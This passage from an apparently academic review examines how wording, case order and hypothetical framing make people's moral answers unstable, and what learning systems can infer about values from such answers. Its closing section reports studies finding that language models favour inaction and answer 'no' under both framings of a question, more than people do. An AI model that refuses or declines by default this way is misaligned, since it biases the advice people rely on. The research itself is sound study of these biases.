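On this approach, answers lose value gradually as their reliability falls towards 50%, and they carry no information only at exactly 50%. An answer that matches the person's view 55% of the time, the level Sinnott-Armstrong considers too low for justification, still multiplies the odds by about 1.2. Fourteen independent answers of that kind, all pointing the same way, would raise an even chance to about 94%, as would two agreeing answers that each match the person's view 80% of the time.

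All of these calculations require the answers to be independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. Answers that share a frame aren't independent. Suppose Anna's settled view decides her answer on 60% of topics, and the wording decides it on the other 40%. The wording is as likely to favour her view as to oppose it, so her answers match her view 60% + 20% = 80% of the time, as before. But if a researcher asks her the same question again in the same wording, whatever decided her first answer decides the second one too. A second "no" therefore adds no evidence, and the probability that "no" is her settled view stays at 80%, even after ten answers. A researcher who wrongly treated the ten answers as independent would multiply ten 4s together and put the odds at about a million to one.

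Asking Anna again with the opposite wording would be much more informative. In this simplified example, if the wording had produced her first "no", the opposite wording would produce a "yes", so two matching answers could only come from her settled view. In reality, people also give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to wording, so matching answers would not prove that she holds that view.

The same mistake is possible across a group. If a thousand people all judge Footbridge before Switch, their average for Switch will look very precise, but it will include whatever error the order introduces. A larger sample doesn't remove that error, because everyone shares it.

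### Moral truth and personal values

McDonald and colleagues mainly discuss whether moral judgements are reliable, meaning likely to be true. Near the end of their article, they ask whether a choice about a loved one's medical care matches the decision-maker's "true moral values". These questions can have different answers, and the same framing evidence has different implications for each.

A settled conviction may be false. Suppose Ben has always believed that lying to strangers is harmless, and says so however the question is worded and whatever order the questions come in. His consistency is weak evidence that the belief is true, since he may have been mistaken all his life. But it is good evidence of what he values, and a researcher who wants to describe his values should record the belief, however wrong it seems. Whether a system should act on such a value is a separate question.

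If "turning the trolley is wrong" and "turning the trolley is not wrong" can't both be true, someone who gives both answers has made at least one mistake about morality, but they may not have misreported their values. They may care almost equally about the five people and the one, and each wording may bring out a concern they have. Or, if people construct their preferences while answering, there may be no settled view for either answer to match. The odds calculation assumes a settled view, so it would still produce a high-confidence figure if there were none.

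If a thousand people consider Footbridge independently and agree that the push is wrong, their agreement may be some evidence that it is wrong, provided that their judgements are better than chance. It is only indirect evidence about Anna's values, since she may disagree with them.

Andow suggests that if frames mostly change the strength of moral intuitions, philosophers could ignore strength and rely only on which way each intuition points. He doubts they could fully do this, because people may weigh strong and weak intuitions differently without deciding to. The remedy wouldn't work even in principle for someone modelling a person's values, because a system that chooses between kidney patients needs a weight for each consideration as well as a direction.

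## Do answers about unfamiliar cases say anything about ordinary life?

Suppose Anna always says it is wrong to push the man off the bridge in Footbridge, regardless of the wording, the order of the cases or the day she is asked. Her answer is stable, but it may be a poor guide to what she values at work, in a hospital or at the polls, where she won't face such a choice. Philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything about ordinary cases from such strange ones. Psychologists also worry that we can't, and some have tested this by giving people real choices.

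### Invented cases as experiments

Frances Kamm, who builds much of her moral philosophy on invented cases, defends them much as a scientist would defend controlled experiments. In ordinary life, features that might matter morally tend to occur together. Most people who kill do so on purpose, with force and for bad reasons, so someone who condemns ordinary killings may be responding to any of these. To find out whether killing is in itself worse than letting die, a philosopher needs two cases that differ in nothing else, and usually has to invent them.

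James Rachels invented a famous pair of cases in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the other, a man plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Shelly Kagan, who also argues from invented cases, questioned this kind of inference in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) because it assumes that a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes no difference anywhere, as if each feature added a fixed amount to a total. But features may interact. Killing might be much worse than letting die when the victim is a bystander, but no worse when the victim is attacking you. Comparing one pair of cases can't rule this out, even if they differ in only one feature.

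Jonathan Dancy raised a related doubt in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985). He holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. An actual situation always has more features than a story a few lines long, and any of them could change what the others count for. James Wilson describes the problem in scientific terms in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016). A drug trial has internal validity if the drug caused the improvement, and external validity if the drug would also help patients outside the trial. Researchers often strengthen one in ways that weaken the other, for example by excluding anyone with a second illness. Footbridge leaves out the man's family, the law and the chance of failure, which makes the comparison cleaner but the case less like any decision people face.

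In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster distinguishes two objections to using far-fetched cases. The first is that moral principles are for guiding action in this world, so cases from very different worlds are irrelevant. The second is that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. The relevance objection is weak against a philosopher testing a fully general principle, which has to hold in strange cases too, but it is stronger against a researcher who wants to know what a person values in their own life. The reliability objection affects both. People learn to judge from ordinary situations, where shoving strangers is dangerous and hardly ever saves anyone, and they can't easily ignore what they have learned when they consider a strange case.

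In *What Does Matter?* (2012), Barbara Fried objects that the outcomes in these cases are certain. In a trolley case, everyone knows who will die if the bystander acts and who will die if he doesn't. But most of the ways people harm each other, such as driving, building or selling medicines, impose small risks on people nobody can identify in advance. A principle against killing one person to save five gives little guidance about how fast an ambulance may drive through a town.

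### When people don't believe the story

The story in Footbridge stipulates that the man's body will stop the trolley. Someone can read this, understand it and still not believe it. If *p* is the chance that the push works, then on average it saves:

lives saved on balance = 5p − 1

Suppose that Carla would approve of the push if she expected it to save at least three lives on balance. In the story the push is certain to work and saves four, so she should approve. But she knows how heavy trains are and, without noticing, gives the push a 40% chance of working. At those odds it saves only one life on balance, on average, so she says no. In Switch she has no reason to doubt the switch, so she says yes. A researcher who assumes that Carla accepted both stories will wrongly conclude that she objects to using people as a means. Any estimate below 80% would lead to the same mistake.

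To measure such doubts, Greene and colleagues (2009) asked participants how far they had managed to suspend their disbelief, but that question identifies only people who know they doubted the story. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, Kusev and colleagues (2016) instead varied how much people were told. People chose to make the sacrifice more often, and answered faster, when the text fully described the sacrifice and its consequences than when it gave only part of this information. We would expect this if people fill gaps in a story with doubts from ordinary life, but a fuller text also draws attention to the lives saved, which could have the same effect.

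A better test would ask people how likely they think the push is to work. It would also have to randomly vary something that makes success more believable, such as the trolley's weight, because people who hate the idea of pushing may say afterwards that it would have failed. Population cases need similar checks, since some of Caviola and colleagues' participants worried about crowding despite the instructions.

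### Are trolley cases too unrealistic?

Bauman and colleagues (2014) made the best-known criticism of trolley cases in psychology. According to *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, they argue that the cases lack three kinds of realism. A situation has experimental realism if participants find it engaging and take it seriously, mundane realism if it resembles everyday life, and psychological realism if it sets off the same mental processes as everyday decisions.

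A lack of mundane realism, or resemblance to everyday life, need not matter much. Visual illusions reveal how ordinary vision works, even though they look like nothing in most people's homes. The serious objection is that people think about trolleys differently from how they think about real harm.

Defenders reply that similar trade-offs do occur. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, mentions doctors who must choose which patients to treat, and companies that close a small unit to save the remaining jobs. Paul Conway, in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, adds vaccines that harm a few people and save many more. But Guy Kahane comments in the same symposium that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolley-style cases.

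Other defenders say that critics have misunderstood what trolley cases are for. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) point out in *What is the right question for moral psychology to answer?* that few people ever face such a decision, but many of us judge those who do. Plunkett and Greene (2019) argue in *Overlooked evidence and a misunderstanding of what trolley dilemmas do best* that researchers use the cases mainly to study why the same person reacts differently to Switch and Footbridge, not how one person differs from another. This is a good defence of trolley research in psychology, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn Anna's own values from her answers.

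### Real shocks and real money

In Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, 192 Belgian students faced a dilemma they were told was real. Each entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter said the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students only read about this situation and said whether they would press the button.

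Sixteen percent of the students in the room let the shock go to the five mice, compared with 34% of those who imagined the situation. Facing the cages therefore made people more willing to harm one mouse to spare five. Earlier virtual-reality studies had found a similar difference.

All the students had also rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten ordinary dilemmas, on a five-point scale. Among those who only imagined the mice, each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14. Among those who faced the cages, it multiplied the odds of pressing by 1.35, which was not reliably different from 1, the value that would indicate no relationship. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

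The data don't support such a strong conclusion. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the students in the room, which includes the 2.14 found in the other group. *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* (Evans and Brandt, 2019) found no significant difference in the relationship between the two groups. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that their study was too small for that comparison.

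The timing may also have weakened the link. Students who imagined the mice did so straight after rating the dilemmas, while the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later. Rehren's retest results suggest that the answers would have lost some predictive power in that time even if nothing real had been at stake. Since 84% of the students in the laboratory pressed the button, there was also little variation to predict.

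The students may not have fully believed the set-up. On average they said they had been 55% sure that no shocks would be delivered, though only 12 were completely certain. They answered after learning that the shocks were fake, so hindsight may have raised the figure. Most had still felt very uncomfortable. A doubt that applies equally to both cages shouldn't change which choice is better, but it may make pressing the button feel less serious.

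Later experiments used human recipients. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 participants decide whether two people would receive painful electric shocks or a third person would receive one instead. The shocks were real, and the recipients were working with the researchers. According to the abstract, answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the hypothetical answers seem to have given some information about what people would do, but not much.

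Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. A measure of response stability would count them as inconsistent, although someone who wants to share out the burden is applying the same value to a changed situation. Other participants gave reasons that a standard trolley case leaves out. Some thought the two people sitting together had each other for support, while the third was already unlucky to be alone. Such reasons support Dancy's point that the extra features of an actual situation can change the verdict. But a defender of simple cases can answer that researchers needed a simpler case for comparison to learn what these features add.

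Dickinson tested whether hypothetical answers predict later choices. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier and gave them 15 scenarios in which other participants' one-dollar bonuses replaced the people on the tracks. In each scenario, they decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy the bonuses in its path. He then picked scenarios and groups at random and paid the bonuses accordingly.

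People who had always minimised deaths in the hypothetical cases were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in all 12 scenarios where the numbers on the two tracks differed. But in half of those scenarios one track was empty, so nobody had to lose anything. In the six that required a sacrifice, the difference was only 7 points and not statistically significant on a standard two-sided test. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection predicted choices more reliably than personality did, so the link between the two sets of choices may partly reflect a habit of reading carefully rather than a view about sacrifice. Losing a dollar is also minor enough that people who would never sacrifice a life might readily sacrifice a bonus.

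Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared hypothetical and real trolley problems before the mouse study. In one of their experiments, participants' decisions affected how donated meals were distributed among children. Bostyn and Roets reply that taking away a meal the experiment had provided is different from hurting someone. People's hypothetical answers may match their conduct in one of these cases but not the other.

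### Bad forecasts and weak wills

When someone's conduct doesn't match their answer, they may have forecast their own behaviour badly, or they may have acted against their values. To tell which, researchers need to measure separately what a person thinks one should do, what they expect to do, and what they do. In the mouse study, researchers asked what was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, asked "Would you press the button?" in the imagined version, and recorded what students did in the laboratory. The gap between 34% and 16% is therefore a difference between forecasts and conduct, and doesn't show that anyone acted against their own moral judgement.

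FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, studied a choice in which self-interest plays a larger part. Participants received £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to reduce or prevent a painful shock to someone they had met. They could keep whatever was left, and a random draw could multiply it by up to ten. They watched a recording of the other person's hand that they believed was live video.

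The 20 people who made real choices kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and kept an imaginary £1.53 on average, and only 7% kept anything. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% wrongly expected participants to protect the other person more when the choice was real.

A further experiment makes it less certain that people were failing to live up to their values, as they seemed to be. As the researchers added detail to the hypothetical version, people kept more imaginary money at each step. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, imagining only the money and the later shocks. They kept about as much as people who had made the choice for real. With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a true difference of about £3, but that is much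 less than the original gap of £11.

So the choice being hypothetical can't explain most of the gap. The short description asked people whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it, while the detailed task let them pay part of the cost in every round. Someone who would never choose to let a stranger suffer for £20 may still keep 50 pence at a time. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people given few details fall back on the moral rule against harming others, whereas a more detailed situation makes the money matter more to them. The switch from one all-or-nothing choice to a series of partial payments could also explain part of the effect.

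The most detailed version seems to have predicted conduct well, but that doesn't show that people approve of what they will do. A person may correctly predict that they will keep £12 and still think it wrong. A researcher who treated the real choices as a direct measure of values would conclude that these participants thought a stranger's pain mattered less than modest sums of money, a description many of them would probably reject.

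When people depart from their answers in ways that benefit themselves, as they did with the money, it is plausible that they acted against their values. The students in the mouse study had nothing obvious to gain from pressing the button, and doing nothing would have been easier. It therefore seems more likely that they had mispredicted what they would do, although an experimenter was in the room and they may have wanted to be seen helping the five mice. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge a situation they have never experienced, or that the wish to look virtuous may influence hypothetical answers more than real choices.

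How people feel about a decision may also tell us something that the decision itself does not. Students who had approved more strongly of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision on the mice. Perhaps the dilemmas had measured something they cared about, even though nearly everyone then pressed the button. But discomfort can also come from squeamishness, so it would help to ask people later whether they stand by what they did. Someone who says "I should have paid" probably fell short of a value they hold, while someone who says the shocks were milder than they had imagined has corrected a belief about the situation. Neither reply is conclusive, because people also invent justifications for what they have already done.

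### What could take the place of conduct in population cases

Nobody chooses between a world of a thousand people and a world of a billion, so researchers can't compare people's answers about such worlds with their behaviour. A few real decisions do affect who will exist, such as whether to have another child, but couples also consider their own hopes, health and money, not only any view they have about whether a happy life adds value to the world. Parents who stop at two may still think a third child would have made the world better.

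Experimenters could give participants small choices with real consequences, such as how to divide a donation between a charity that helps infertile couples have children and one that improves the lives of existing children. Participants' sympathy for the couples would still affect the result. To separate that sympathy from the value participants place on the new life, experimenters could vary how well the future child is likely to live while keeping the benefit to the parents the same.

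Asking people what they had pictured would also help. If someone rejects a huge population, a researcher can ask how crowded the imagined world was, what an ordinary day there was like and whether the inhabitants were glad to be alive. If the answers contradict the description, the person was judging a different case, as Carla was.

Researchers could also use a series of cases that runs from familiar to remote, starting with a couple considering a third child, then a country whose policies affect the birth rate, and finally whole planets. They could fit a model to people's answers about the familiar cases and test whether it predicts their answers about the remote ones. Accurate predictions would give some reason to think that the same values lie behind both sets of answers. If the predictions failed, researchers could see where in the series the answers diverge, but they would need further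 questions to find out why.

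## What can a learning system infer from answers that change?

Anyone who builds a learning system has to specify how a person's values produce the answers the system receives, including the ones that change. A simple specification adds two numbers:

log-odds of "yes" = value + frame effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a "yes" to the chance of a "no". They are 0 when both answers are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely. The value is how strongly the person favours "yes" apart from the presentation, and the frame effect is the influence of the wording or the order of the cases. The formula gives only the chance of an answer, which allows for random variation.

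Suppose Anna's value for "pushing the man is wrong" is 1. A wording that adds 0.8 gives log-odds of 1.8, so she says "yes" 86% of the time. A wording that subtracts 0.8 gives log-odds of 0.2, so she says "yes" 55% of the time. Without the frame effect, this is the Bradley-Terry model, where the value is the gap between two scores.

### What repetition repairs

Suppose someone has a settled view and departs from it 14% of the time, with each departure independent of the others. The majority of three answers is wrong when at least two of them are departures:

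3 × 0.14² × 0.86 + 0.14³ ≈ 0.05

A majority of three therefore errs about 5% of the time, and a majority of five about 2%. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer about as often as this calculation assumes when they judged the closest pair of kidney patients. Rehren's 14% is the share of answers that changed sides between two sessions. Either of the two answers could be the departure, so that figure corresponds to a departure rate of about 8%, at which a majority of three would err less than 2% of the time.

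Repeating a question doesn't help to find the settled view of someone who is equally likely to give either answer, because they don't have one. A group average can hide such people. If 72% of respondents always gave the same answer and the other 28% answered at random, the average rate of departure would also be 14%, and using each person's majority answer would not lower it. Repetition would still help to identify the second group, since someone who answers at random has only a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same answer five times.

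### Which wording is neutral?

More answers to the same wording give a better estimate of value plus frame effect, but they can't separate the two. In the disease problem, 72% chose the sure option when the text described lives saved, and 22% when it described deaths. If we convert these figures to log-odds for the group as a whole, we get:

value + effect of "saved" = 0.94

value + effect of "die" = −1.27

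Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two frame effects differ by 2.21. The value itself could be anything, because two equations can't determine three unknowns.

| Assumption | Value | Support for the sure option without a frame effect |
|---|---|---|
| The two frame effects are equal and opposite | −0.16 | 46% |
| "Saved" is neutral | 0.94 | 72% |
| "Die" is neutral | −1.27 | 22% |

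All three rows fit the data perfectly. A value corresponding to 90% support would fit too, if both wordings pushed people towards the gamble and "die" pushed harder. A larger sample wouldn't help, and neither would a third wording, which adds an equation but also another unknown. Before using a version that mentions both the 200 saved and the 400 dead as the standard, someone would have to judge that it is neutral, and it would still have to mention one of the numbers first.

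Economists have a similar problem when arbitrary features of a decision affect what people choose. Goldin and Reck (2020) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that, with plausible extra assumptions, we can infer the preferences of people who choose consistently across frames. They illustrate their methods with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. In the disease problem, if we assume that the wording never pushes anyone towards the option it makes less popular, then 22% of people would choose the sure option under either wording, 28% would choose the gamble under either, and the other 50% would follow the wording. Among the half who choose consistently, 44% prefer the sure option.

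Goldin and Reck point out that extending that figure to everyone requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. If those who follow the wording have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, the overall share who prefer the sure option is also 44%. It rises to 72% if they all prefer the sure option and falls to 22% if they all prefer the gamble. The extra assumption rules out 90%, but the remaining range is wide.

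### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is not limited to framing. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function states how much the person values each outcome or act, and the planner turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes:

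behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know what the person would do in every possible situation, so no further observation could help. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Anna's refusal to push the man, along with everything else she does, fits each of these descriptions:

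- She values exactly what she does and acts on her values perfectly.
- She values the opposite of what she does and always chooses what is worst by her own standards.
- She values nothing and just behaves this way.

Preferring the simplest description does little to help choose between the three above, because all of them are about as simple as a description can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. That program can't be much shorter than one for Anna's behaviour, because every description has to reproduce her behaviour. Each of the three adds only a line or two, such as "assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does".

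A realistic description is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of Anna's biases is and when it applies. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Reversing both the values and the planner gives another description, about as long, in which Anna wants the opposite of what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture that realistic descriptions are longer with informal arguments, but the reversal doesn't depend on it.

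The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the realistic description would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they argue that a reasonable language should express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't eliminate the strange descriptions, because a program can detect their special form and run them almost as fast as the behaviour itself.

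People constantly infer each other's wishes, and often agree on what those wishes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

A learning system could also look inside the decision-maker. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to find which calculation led to the call, but only if they knew what the variables meant. Doing the same with a human brain is far harder.

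The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that when two theories always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability. Someone who only wants predictions can use either theory, but the choice matters for a system that acts on Anna's behalf, because it would do opposite things depending on whether she values what she does or its opposite.

In practice, we can reject the reversed Anna with a mild assumption, such as that people's choices usually serve their values. We can't use that assumption to determine which wording of the disease problem is neutral, because people could be choosing fairly sensibly on any of the three readings in the table. If we ask them which answer they stand by, we must also assume that this second answer is more trustworthy than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can also change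 how people assess their own values.

### Wording, order and position

Some framing effects can be averaged out because the study design makes them equal and opposite. In their kidney study with up to five sessions, Keswani and colleagues randomised which patient appeared on the left each time, and the order of the patients' features. If someone tends to favour the patient on the left, this raises the log-odds of choosing Patient A when A is on the left and lowers them by the same amount when A is on the right, so averaging the two log-odds removes the effect.

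There is no such symmetry between "saved" and "die", or between judging Switch first and judging it after Footbridge. Randomising wording and order is still worthwhile, because it measures how much they change answers and prevents everyone's answers from sharing the same error. The researcher still has to decide where the neutral point lies. The system also needs to record which version each person saw, or it will mistake the effect of the wording for random variation.

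### Letting people say they are undecided

Forced choices can hide indecision, much as they hid support for equal treatment in the self-driving car cases. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also flip a coin, and did so in 30% of their answers. If they had no preference when they flipped, then leaving out the flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, should give the same split as in the forced group.

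| Way of counting | More popular patient | Less popular patient |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% | 17% |
| Coin flips left out | 89% | 11% |
| Coin flips split evenly | 77% | 23% |

Neither method reproduces the forced result. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin gave about 71% of their forced votes to the more popular patient. They leaned toward one patient but didn't want that preference to decide who got the kidney. The statistical test seems to have treated every vote as independent, although each person cast 15, so it probably overstates how certain this result is.

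McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose between them, people overwhelmingly favoured the one who drank less, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. A system trained on the forced choices would learn a heavy penalty for one extra drink a week.

Their second study compared five models of indecision. Each model gives both patients a score and predicts a coin flip under a different condition: the scores are close, the scores are far apart, both are low, both are high, or neither patient is clearly better on every feature. For each of the 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once, the researchers fitted the models to 20 answers and tested them on another 20.

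The "close scores" model fitted best for 29 people, the "both high" model for 22, and the last model for nobody. But the models differed little in how well they predicted answers. For the typical person, the two leading models gave the actual answer a probability of about 43% or 44%, compared with 41% for a standard choice model and 33% for guessing among three options. People may well have different reasons for being undecided, but 20 answers aren't enough to identify one person's reason with much confidence.

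An undecided option mainly helps when answers change because the choice is difficult or nearly tied. It doesn't remove framing effects, and its wording matters, because "flip a coin" and "both patients deserve the kidney" express different attitudes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models rarely chose such options, however the researchers worded them, while people used the coin flip more widely. A developer who used a language model's answers in place of people's would therefore lose much of the information that undecided answers provide.

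### Choosing the next question

In active learning, a system uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, rather than asking questions at random. If Anna always favours younger patients over heavy drinkers, for example, the system would learn little by asking her about that again. But the most informative questions are often close choices, which get the least stable answers.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, using simulated respondents whose true weights they knew. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One picks the pair whose options the current model scores most nearly equal, and the other, a Bayesian method, picks the pair whose answer should be most informative about the person's preferences. They trained each method on at most 50 answers, then tested its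 predictions on 1,000 new ones.

They modelled random variation in two ways. The first keeps the respondent's weights fixed and adds an error when the respondent compares the two totals, so answers are least reliable when the totals are close. The Bayesian method still did better than random questions, even with a lot of error and after as few as 20 questions. The second varies the weights themselves from question to question, and both adaptive methods then lost nearly all their advantage. Varying the weights also makes answers about very different patients less reliable, because a small change in a weight has a large effect when it multiplies a large difference.

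Lasting changes caused more trouble. With five features and a respondent who began relying on only the most important one after ten questions, the Bayesian method was outperforming random questions again within ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions from then on, and sometimes did worse. They chose their questions based on earlier answers that no longer reflected the respondent's preferences.

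The adaptive methods also lost most of their advantage when the model had the wrong form. Some respondents used if-then rules or features that were missing from the model. A system that can represent only a fixed weight for each feature can't correct for this, whichever questions it asks.

Active learning therefore reduces the number of questions needed when people have fairly fixed weights and make occasional errors. It doesn't address framing, and it may make order effects harder to remove, because each person's sequence of questions depends on their own answers. Keswani and colleagues recommend finding out how stable people's preferences are in a given setting before using active learning there.

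### Correcting errors and favouring recent answers

Some training methods assume that a certain share of the answers are wrong. Keswani and colleagues cite one by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) for training language models on noisy feedback. A simple percentage shows the idea. If people give the opposite of their settled answer with probability e, then:

settled share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

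With e = 0.14, an observed 70% for Patient A is corrected to (0.70 − 0.14) / 0.72, or about 78%. The corrected figure is higher because random errors had moved the observed result towards an even split.

The correction works only if the errors are random and the assumed error rate is right. Easy kidney pairs produce far fewer errors than close ones, and applying a 14% error rate to a pair on which 99% of answers agree would give an impossible corrected figure of 118%. Frame effects aren't random. If everyone had seen the "saved" wording of the disease problem, the same formula would raise support for the sure option from 72% to 81%. If the two frame effects are equal and opposite, true support is 46%, so the correction would move the estimate further from the truth.

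To deal with lasting changes, a system can give more weight to recent answers. Keswani and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Son and colleagues. It makes sense if people work out their preferences as they go, but it loses information if they don't. For example, if each session counts half as much as the next and the person's preferences haven't changed, five sessions provide only about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones.

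Recent answers can also be worse, for instance if some people in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should perhaps ignore such a change, but a record of choices doesn't show whether tiredness caused it. Ordinary tiredness should wear off between sessions about two days apart, so it would be a less likely explanation if people still relied on few features at the start of the next session. Boredom with the whole task could still produce the same pattern.

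### Asking for reasons

Researchers can also ask people why they chose as they did. In the 20 interviews about kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were helping a hospital committee to write its rules, then discussed three pairs of patients with each of them. The interviews revealed several habits that a model with one fixed weight per feature would miss:

- Some people cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.
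- Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.
- Some ignored small differences. One person dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life gained.
- Two people thought that dependent children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

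Suppose Ben has the first of these habits. He considers whether a patient has dependents but not how many, and if two patients are equal in that respect, he favours the one who has waited longer. A model that gives each dependent the same weight might learn from other pairs to favour a patient with two dependents over a patient with one. When Ben chooses the patient with one dependent and the longer wait, the model treats his answer as noise. Repeating the pair would reveal the mistake, because Ben would give the same answer every time.

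More flexible models could represent Ben's rule, but they need more data. In McElfresh and colleagues' study, a small neural network fitted the typical person's 20 training answers almost perfectly but predicted that person's other answers slightly worse than guessing would.

The interviews also showed that people can give a feature similar weight for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because they expected the patient to neglect the new kidney. Others thought the patient was partly responsible for the illness. Both groups would choose the patient who doesn't drink, but they might disagree about a patient who drank heavily for years and has now recovered. To predict that disagreement, a learning system would need either examples of such patients or people's reasons.

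Reasons can explain some changes in answers, too. One person had said that the number of hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, then started to count it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the interview, and others wanted more information about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may give different answers if they fill in missing details differently each time. If that is the cause, the person's values haven't changed, and the remedy is to describe the patients more fully.

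Asking people for their reasons has its own problems. Most people felt they weighed features against each other, but could say only which mattered more, not by how much. Some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The reasons they give may also be justifications after the fact, and being interviewed may change what they think.

Reasons might also show whether frame effects work as the formula at the start assumes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models people as having several priorities, some of which may be inactive, and so have no influence, when they answer a particular question. A wording might then change the answer by activating a different priority, instead of adding a push unrelated to the person's values. If so, a system that subtracted the frame effect would remove part of what the person cares about.

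Researchers could test this by making the same wording change in many stories, such as adding a line that stresses that people ought to keep their promises. If the wording adds a fixed bias against the act, it should shift the log-odds by about the same amount in every story. If it activates a priority about promises, it should have a large effect when the act would break a promise and hardly any when no promise is at stake.

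## Do language models show the same framing effects?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Because models learn from people, some researchers have proposed using them in place of survey respondents. A model can judge Switch a thousand times in an afternoon for very little money, and it would be especially useful if its answers depended less on wording than people's do.

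### "No" to both questions

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In the first experiment, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample judged 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought. Two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, used reworded dilemmas and everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

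*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. A researcher who used only questions where altruism required no action would conclude that the models were almost always altruistic.

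The models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put. Suppose one version asks whether you would leave an important call to help your roommate, and another asks whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Someone who prefers inaction should say "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so answering "no" to both is a different bias from preferring inaction. On the Reddit cases, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two kinds of question, while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

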